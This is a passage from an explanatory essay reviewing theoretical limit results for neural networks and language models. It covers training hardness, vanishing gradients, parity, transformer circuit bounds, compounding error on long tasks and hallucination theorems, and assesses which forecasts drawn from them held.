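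One of those problems is to divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. If the items are a, b and c, and the list contains {a, b} and {b, c}, then putting b in one group and a and c in the other works. With 100 items there are about 10^30 ways to assign them. Blum and Rivest turned each item into a negative training example and each listed subset into a positive one, and added a few more examples. A hidden unit can separate a group's negative examples from all the positive examples only if no listed subset lies entirely within that group. Weights that fit all the examples therefore give a valid division.

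Blum and Rivest took this as evidence that training networks is "intrinsically difficult", and wrote that methods such as backpropagation were likely to run slowly. Allowing some errors does not remove the difficulty in general, because Stephen Judd had already proved that, for some networks, getting even two-thirds of the training examples right is NP-complete. But Blum and Rivest also noted that a problem that is hard for one network might be easy for another with a different input encoding.

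"Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete" describes a network whose output unit responds when exactly one of its two hidden units is on. Training this network is NP-complete if each input can take three values. But a single unit can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and its weights can be found quickly. This works because two numbers have opposite signs exactly when their product is negative, and multiplying two weighted sums gives a weighted sum of the inputs and their products. With 100 inputs, the single unit is easier to train even though it has about 5,000 weights and the original network has about 200.

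The difficulty of training also depends on the type of unit. Blum and Rivest believed their result would extend to the smooth S-shaped units used with backpropagation. DasGupta (1994) reported that for such units the problem is "not in general NP-hard", and that for some S-shaped curves it is trivial. However, the same work proved that training is NP-complete for a network of units whose response consists of straight segments. DasGupta (1995) added that the difficulty disappears if the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of examples grows, and suggested changing a network's architecture during training.

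*Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Abrahamsen and colleagues, later strengthened the theorem. It showed that finding weights with a total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. Yet Zhang and colleagues easily fitted even random labels on 50,000 images, using a network with about 32 weights per image.

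In *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018), Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang proved a result that partly explains this. If some small network with two or three layers and smooth units would predict the data well, then a sufficiently larger network trained by a form of gradient descent will predict almost as well within a manageable number of steps. The number of examples needed hardly depends on the larger network's size. In the larger network, there is a good solution close to every point that training passes through, so training does not have to search for a rare one.

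If the small network has large weights, its smooth units act almost like on/off units, and this guarantee may require an impractically large network or training set. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no much better guarantee can cover all such cases.

Blum and Rivest's theorem applies to a network fixed in advance and covers every possible training set, including those that encode hard puzzles. In practice, people can train a larger network, and data such as photographs does not encode those puzzles. The theorem was a good reason to stop looking for a method that trains every network perfectly, but it was not a reliable basis for predicting how long training would take on real tasks.

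### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagation calculates how a weight in an early layer affects the final error. In a chain with one unit per layer, it multiplies together one factor for every later layer, where each factor is a weight times the slope of that unit's response. For the S-shaped unit that Rumelhart and colleagues used most often, the slope is the output times one minus the output, which is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, ten layers shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size. Much larger weights can make the correction far too large.

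Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues proved a related result for recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their own state back in at each step. If such a network stores information in a way that resists noise, the influence of early inputs on the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

Researchers did have trouble training deep networks for years, and many concluded that backpropagation could not make good use of many layers. But the calculation depends on the factors being small, and designers can change them. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a recurrent network with memory cells that carry a value from one step to the next with a factor of 1. Later networks, including one by Krizhevsky and colleagues in 2012, used units that pass positive inputs through unchanged, which gives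 them a slope of 1 whenever they are active.

Another remedy is to add each layer's input to its output, which adds 1 to the layer's factor. If that makes each factor 1.01, the product over 100 layers is about 2.7, whereas 100 factors of 0.25 multiply to about 10^-60. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues used this method to train an image network with 152 layers.

The forecast that deep networks would remain hard to train failed because it left out two conditions of the analysis, S-shaped units and small starting weights. A forecast limited to deep networks that met those conditions would have been good. The analysis was still valuable because it showed what designers had to change.

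### No-free-lunch theorems

According to the textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning method does badly on some source of data. David Wolpert's version, published in 1996, concerns a method's average performance over all possible labellings. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of five. There are eight ways to label the other three. Whatever the learner predicts for them, even the opposite of what the evidence suggests, it gets an average of 1.5 right across those eight ways. If every labelling counts equally, no method is better than any other on inputs it has not seen.

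People have often cited such theorems as proof that no general-purpose learning method is possible and that every kind of task needs its own. Minsky and Papert expected something similar, without relying on this theorem. They thought a nearly universal perceptron had little chance of solving a hard problem if its detectors had not been chosen for the task. Developers now train transformers by gradient descent to handle text, images, speech and protein sequences, with fairly small changes from one to the next.

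The theorem does not exclude this, because real tasks are nothing like an average over all labellings. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to label them. Fewer than 2^1,001 of these labellings have a description of 1,000 bits or less. Almost all the labellings in the theorem's average therefore have no usable pattern. A learner that prefers simple rules does better on the rare labellings that have a pattern, and worse on labellings that nobody wants to predict.

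The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner needs some preference among rules, since the data alone cannot justify a prediction about unseen inputs. Bengio and LeCun drew this modest conclusion in 2007, although the theorem gave them no reason to choose deep networks.

### Large parity functions

The networks of Rumelhart and colleagues learned parity for up to eight bits, but a harder version of the task has been difficult to learn with gradient descent. The inputs are random strings of 50 bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. The learner has to work out the rule from the strings and labels alone.

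Any two different subsets give the same label for exactly half of all strings. A guess that has 24 of 25 hidden positions right therefore predicts no better than a coin toss, so gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow. Each update depends on the hidden rule only through correlations between the labels and quantities that the network computes from the strings. For any such quantity, scaled so that its average square is 1, the squared correlation averages at most 1/2^50 over all the subsets. A typical correlation is then about 0.00000003, and distinguishing it from chance variation would require averaging over about 2^50, or 10^15, examples.

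The argument applies to any network design. Michael Kearns proved in the early 1990s that no efficient method can learn parity if it uses only approximate averages over the data. Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues found in experiments published in 2017 that networks trained on parity did no better than guessing once the strings had 30 bits.

A few dozen examples are enough to identify the subset. Each example gives one equation in 50 unknowns, one per position, for whether that position belongs to the subset. With 60 random examples, the chance that any wrong subset also fits is only about 1 in 1,000, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly by elimination, the method that schools teach for ordinary equations. The VC dimension of this class of rules is only 50, so it is easy to learn by the standards of capacity theory. But capacity determines how many examples are enough to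 identify a rule, and is little help in predicting whether a particular training method will find it.

Even this result may not hold if the hidden subset contains only two or three positions, because the correlations can then be large enough for gradient descent to use. The proof also requires averaged or slightly noisy updates. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a specially constructed network, trained on one example at a time with sufficiently precise arithmetic, can imitate any efficient learning method, including elimination, though nobody trains networks that way in practice.

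In 2017, a forecaster could safely have predicted that by 2020 no standard network trained only on labelled random strings would learn a 50-bit parity rule with a hidden subset of about 25 positions. Predicting that no AI system would ever solve such a problem would have been much riskier, because a language model that can write and run code can solve it by recognising the task and writing a short program for Gaussian elimination.

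### Which limits held

All these mathematical results are still true. The failed forecasts left out a condition that engineers could change, such as the number of trained layers, the slope of the units or the size of the network. Some also assumed that real data would be as difficult as the hardest data a theorist could construct.

The limit on parity has lasted because it has few conditions that researchers could change to avoid it. It covers every ordinary network design, nearly every hidden subset, and random strings rather than specially constructed ones. It applies to what training finds, and the trained networks do no better than guessing. A limit like this is much stronger evidence about a method's future than a proof that some unlucky data set exists, though it is evidence only about that method.

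Whether a limit lasts also depends on whether people want to remove it. Vanishing gradients held back speech and image recognition, so researchers worked on them until they had several remedies. Few people need a neural network to learn a 50-bit parity rule from labelled strings, because elimination can already find the rule. The 1969 theorem about connected figures also still holds, but hardly anyone now builds the machines it describes.

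These cases cannot show how often forecasts based on limit results fail. They are famous examples chosen to illustrate the questions, and a failed forecast makes a better story than a limit that holds. When a limit holds, researchers may read the proof and try something else, which leaves little to record. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to list all the limit results from, say, ten years of one conference, write down the forecast people drew from each, and only then check what happened.

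## 2019 to 2026: arguments that transformers cannot carry out long reasoning

A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, then adds that token to the input and uses the same layers to produce the next. Since 2019, critics have given several reasons why transformers should fail at reasoning that takes many steps. Some theorems establish limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute. Critics have also argued that small errors build up from token to token. In some experiments, models failed on longer problems of a familiar type.

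### What one pass can compute

In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take in information from other positions, with more weight on those that score highest. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers have trouble with two simple tasks on long inputs: parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, and checking whether every bracket in a string closes in the right order.

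The proof is clearest for hard attention, which takes information only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the input bits so that attention goes to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so the network gets one of the two strings wrong.

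Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions. Changing one of n symbols then changes the network's final state by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. Two long strings that differ in one symbol therefore produce almost the same state, even if one has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number. But the size of the change also depends on the weights, and for any maximum length there is a transformer that makes no errors up to that length. Hahn wrote that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations".

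Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, found a more general limit. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under that assumption, a circuit of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass, and the circuit's size grows no faster than some power of the input length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a very large team could solve by working in parallel for a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. They include parity and adding a long list of numbers.

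Suppose five different balls sit under five cups, and each line of a list describes one way to rearrange the cups. Working out where each ball ends up is easy one line at a time, but most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do it for lists of every length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that if this belief, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is correct, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a certain chain-following task in one pass.

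The list may have to be extremely long before the limit matters. Two rearrangements in a row have the same effect as a single one, so a network could merge the lines in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 lines and 20 for about a million. At two layers per round, a 40-layer network could handle a million lines if it learned this method during training.

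Merrill and Sabharwal listed other tasks that a transformer cannot solve perfectly in one pass if similar conjectures hold, including planning and solving systems of linear equations. They warned that the result applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. They also noted that their set-up excludes models that read their own output. Language models read their own output whenever they write more than one token.

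### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. In the cup task, the model can write down the order of the balls after each line. Each pass then needs only the latest order and the next line.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

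| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known example of a problem that benefits |
| About n | Any task that means tracking a fixed set of possible states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

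The positive results show that a slightly modified transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape. If there is no limit on the number of tokens written, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

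Chain of thought makes computation slower. The cup task with 1,000 lines takes about 1,000 passes through the network instead of one, and a method that needs n² steps takes 100 million passes for an input of 10,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes was "likely intractable in practice". *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps makes more problems solvable, so there is no general way to avoid the extra steps.

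Experiments also show that written steps matter. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test in which Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The model solved 20.6% of them with written steps and 5.2% without. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and add them. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100.

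The circuit theorems do not explain the failure to add six numbers, because addition is in TC⁰. Trained networks evidently do far less than their layers allow, so the theoretical limit is a poor estimate of what a model can do in one pass.

These theorems do better on another of the six questions for limit results. They cover every possible setting of the weights, so no improvement in training can get around them. But they assume a fixed way of answering, and developers changed it by letting models write out steps and run programs. The theorems also rule out only perfect performance on inputs of every length, including the hardest inputs, so a network that tracked the cups correctly in 99% of ordinary cases would not contradict them. They give no date or input length at which a particular model should fail.

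### Compounding error

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models needs no circuits. A slide quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance.

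If the model catches and repairs 95% of its errors, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.05% per step, and the chance of success at 1,000 steps rises to 61%. At 10,000 steps, it is 0.7%. Repairing a fixed share of errors therefore allows tasks 20 times as long at the same success rate, but the chance of success still decays exponentially with length.

Repeated chances to recover can stop the decay. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a process that can go off track and come back. If the chance per step is 1% for going off track and 20% for returning, the probability of being on track settles at about 95% and is the same after 100 steps as after 10,000. This is a reasonable model of programming with automatic tests, which keep failing until someone fixes the fault, but a bad model of tasks with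 irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" when explaining the argument in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Suppose that a model misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of 1,000-step tasks. If its errors were independent, it would complete only 0.004% of them.

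Errors may also concentrate in a few tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens carried the 1% risk of error, a 1,000-token text would have a 40% chance of containing no errors.

In the same interview, LeCun argued that a language model's reasoning must be primitive because it uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. But a model that writes a chain of thought can write more tokens for a harder question. He expected that within a few years many systems would be able to plan their answers, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of language models that write one token at a time. The reasoning models that arrived later that year still wrote one token at a time. LeCun could reply that writing out candidate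 steps is not what he meant by planning, because he thought planning should happen in an abstract representation before the system produces any words.

### How success falls on long tasks

METR's data on AI agents' success at tasks of different lengths let researchers test the formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour ones.

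The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did not fit the model. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

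In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that had fitted a curve with one more constant, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of one hour, these values give:

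| Task length | Constant rate | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the simple formula predicts, and worse on short ones. The data provide little evidence about very high reliability, because two curves that fit about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predict an agent will complete 99% of the time.

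Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same falling curve, so the curve doesn't imply that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. Then 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 7% of the remaining attempts fail in the eleventh, because nearly all of those are on the easier tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

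Zhao also tested whether a model completes the first part of a long task as reliably as it completes the same steps alone. The model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, it got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore be too low for long ones, which makes the simple formula too optimistic.

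Sinha and colleagues found another way that errors depend on one another, which is that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. In their main experiment, the model received a word in each turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, they replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made later. The same happened with larger models.

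Reasoning models' accuracy in the hundredth turn stayed the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest sum that each reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 10,000 steps.

These results suggest using LeCun's formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete. When the error rate per step, e, is small, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without an error. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% extends this 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. So even if each model's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, the feasible length can grow exponentially from one model to the next, as METR's time horizons have done.

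The algebra of compounding error is correct, but it gives an estimate only if someone has measured e, the error rate per step, and how errors depend on one another in the task. LeCun's version leaves out checking, holds e fixed although developers keep reducing it, and treats any wrong step as a failure of the whole answer. It also gives no date by which its prediction should come true.

### Problems that grow longer

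Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent ones. They represented each problem as a graph of small operations to measure how many steps the solution took and how many results a solver had to track at once. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

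To check whether the models lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data, but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions did not help with larger problems, and neither did training it for far longer, which cost $50,000 for one run. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of calculations they had seen before instead of learning the procedure. They argued that producing text one token at a time was a fundamental obstacle that step-by-step instructions could not remove.

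The experiments support the first conclusion for the models and training they tested. The second conclusion goes beyond that evidence, because GPT-3 had learned only to imitate text, without reinforcement learning. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products and some additions. GPT-5's sums of more than 2,000 numbers are a different task, but they show that a model writing one token at a time can carry out far longer calculations than those GPT-4 failed at.

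Apple researchers made a similar case about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models made good first moves but did much worse beyond about eight disks. The models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard, and they often did worse than ordinary language models on simple puzzles.

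Part of the sharp drop comes from measuring difficulty by the number of disks, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With an independent error rate of 0.2% per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 60% for eight disks, 13% for ten and 2% for eleven. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the Hanoi result to errors in execution. The models followed the right plan for many moves, so they evidently had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

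*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested this explanation by asking several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and programs for this puzzle are so common in textbooks that a model could write one from memory. But the test shows that failing to list every move is different from not knowing the method.

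The Apple researchers replied that randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause of the failures. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most probable token, it still failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and did not fail completely until nine. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still be wrong at some steps.

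Their better evidence is a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, where R1 failed on a version that takes only 11 moves to solve. With an error rate of 0.2% per move, it would have succeeded 98% of the time. The Comment argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Compounding error therefore explains the Hanoi results much better than the failure on the river puzzle, which may show a real weakness in searching.

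Both studies measured what real models had learned from training, rather than proving worst-case bounds. Their weakness as forecasts is that they held the models and the form of the answer fixed. *The Illusion of Thinking* also required a complete, error-free list of moves, though most people would find a program that generates the moves more useful. Neither study named a later date by which models should still fail.

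### Limits that remain

No reply has overturned the limits on answering in one pass. Many of these limits depend on unproved conjectures, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* credits Chen and colleagues with proving, in 2024, the first lower bounds for multi-layer transformers that hold without such a conjecture. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* extends its impossibility result from one pass to any fixed number of written steps. If the conjectures are right, developers cannot make a fixed network solve every long sequential problem with a short answer. They can add layers, written steps or outside tools, each of which requires extra resources.

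Newer papers try to identify where reasoning fails in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) turns the limits for very long inputs into a threshold that depends on a model's design, beyond which the model should hand the work to a tool. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model's advantage over guessing decays exponentially along a single unbroken line of reasoning. But the proof assumes that each step shrinks this advantage, which is most of the conclusion. Splitting the work into segments that each start fresh suppresses the decay. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that models need to break long tasks into parts to carry them out reliably.

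Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still considered language models essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and that his new company had raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from images, video and other data. Scoring his prediction would require a date, a test of human-level intelligence, and a decision about whether a language model that runs programs, checks its results and learns from rewards still counts as the kind of system he has in mind.

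## 2023 to 2026: arguments from unavoidable error, novelty and data

The arguments about long reasoning concern how a transformer computes, but other critics focus on what a language model can learn. They argue that it must sometimes invent facts, that it cannot go beyond its training data, that it could never learn human-like behaviour in a reasonable time, or that developers will run out of text.

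### A truth designed to defeat every model

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as an invented court case. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) tried to prove that no training method can eliminate hallucination.

For their proof, a language model is any computer program that turns one string of text into another and always finishes. The truth is a function that gives each question exactly one correct answer, and a model hallucinates if it gets even one question wrong. Xu and colleagues number all the models in a large family, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible questions too. They then define the truth so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

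| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

This is the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. In a stronger version, which needs more than two possible answers, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

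Xu and colleagues concluded that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, but their proof uses no facts about the real world. For a single finished model, the result is almost trivial, because one can record the model's answers and define different ones as correct, as one could with a pocket calculator. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the proof defines the truth so that the learner fails, and people may never ask about anything like that constructed case.

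They also conceded that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a search engine or a database, and that a model that declines to answer does not hallucinate. The theorem also does not explain errors on questions that a model could in principle answer correctly. Those errors include most of the invented citations and court cases that people complain about.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) gave the best reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They proved that, with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of hallucination can be as low as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. This probability can be low even if the model makes infinitely many errors. Suppose a model is wrong on every question longer than a million characters and right on all the others. If only one question in a billion is that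 long, users will see one error in a billion answers.

Their theorem is no closer to practice than the one they were answering. It assumes nothing about language or the truth, so the training data would have to cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 characters. But both theorems are true, so a forecaster cannot infer anything about a model's error rate from the fact that it will make infinitely many errors.

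### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a statistical argument to derive a rate of hallucination for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no one can work out from other facts.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Each of those 200 would have been new if it had come last. A method that goes back to Alan Turing therefore estimates that about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its source, so if the model matches it well, about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be for such people. Those dates can't be inferred from the training text, so nearly all of them will be wrong.

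Kalai and Vempala proved that a model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least the share of them that appear once in the training data, minus some small terms and a term for miscalibration. They call a model calibrated if statements to which it gives a total probability of, for example, 20% also make up about 20% of the source. They warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and found no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of most published articles.

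Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to other kinds of error by comparing writing with judging. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random falsehoods. Let V be the number of possible valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

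error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the source.

Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all false statements. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Falsehoods are only half of the test, so these mistakes add 5 percentage points to the judging error, which explains the factor of 2. If the judge instead rejects some valid statements, a calibrated model must assign the missing probability to other rejected statements, nearly all of which are false.

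A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know". In the birthday example, it would make no errors if it gave that answer whenever it would otherwise have invented a date. But its output would no longer match the source, in which people seldom write that they don't know somebody's birthday. The gap δ would rise to about 20%, and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Abstaining does not supply the missing fact, however, and it requires the model to detect that the fact is missing.

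They blame testing for much of the guessing that remains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On those nine, a model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling models the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

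Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark scores a model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, with abstentions counting as zero. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, answering 79% of the questions correctly and so about 12% incorrectly. The company revised the benchmark in between, so the comparison is rough. It also ranks models by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. A model that knows little can therefore do well by nearly always abstaining. In a ranking from earlier in 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

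This argument does much better on the six questions than the diagonal argument. Anyone with the training data can count the facts that appear once. The bound gives a rate, and Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model comes close to that rate. The argument's weak point is that it assumes a fixed training method, while developers keep training models after pretraining.

### What the prompt leaves out

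Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, complains that the diagonal proofs do not show how much failure to expect, and proposes a ceiling for each task. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt removes:

ceiling = (information about the output in the prompt) / (total uncertainty about the output)

Suppose a user might want any of 16 equally likely texts, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A prompt that narrows these to four removes 2 bits, so the ceiling is 50%. If the model can also read the company's style guide, and that leaves only two texts, the ceiling rises to 75%. The last bit may be a matter of taste that no document can settle. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, under which processing a prompt cannot add information about what the user wants. A larger model therefore has the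 same ceiling.

Majumdar's ceiling is 100% for formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code. It may be lower for factual questions and medical diagnosis, but search results or further tests can raise it to 100%. It stays below 100% only for tasks such as creative writing.

The ceiling limits how often a model can match the user's reference text, which may be less often than it satisfies the user. A model that picks one of the last two texts will match the reference half the time, even if the user would be happy with either. Majumdar allows for this with code by counting any program that passes the tests as correct. As evidence for the ceilings, Majumdar notes that the best models have similar scores on most writing benchmarks, well below the maximum, whereas mathematics benchmarks with similarly close scores are nearly solved. That fits the theory, but disagreement among the judges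 of writing could produce the same pattern.

Even when high accuracy is possible, models may not reach it. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. If the questions are clear, missing information cannot explain the remaining failures.

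*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that prompting alone can never make a language model a universal problem solver. It treats a prompt as a channel of limited capacity. If there are more possible tasks than the channel can distinguish, some of them will look the same to the model.

In their example, a patient's pain lies somewhere between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. A report of 7 means the pain is between 0.6 and 0.7. The best estimate is 0.65, with a typical error of about 0.03, and neither more training data nor a better model can reduce that error. A second theorem concerns safety rules. If a rule stops the model from giving an urgent case a probability above 60%, the model cannot give the right answer when that answer is 90%.

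Both theorems are sound, but a human doctor who received the same report would face the same error. A 100-point scale would make the error ten times smaller, and a doctor or a model can also ask a question. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to about 15,600 bits, enough to distinguish 2^15,600 tasks. Sensible prose carries far less, but the limit will still usually be the user's knowledge or patience rather than the prompt's capacity. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory could reduce the problem. Their result supports a forecast that systems with access to a user's files will do better than systems that see only a short request, but it is little help in predicting how AI will compare with people.

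### Going beyond the training data

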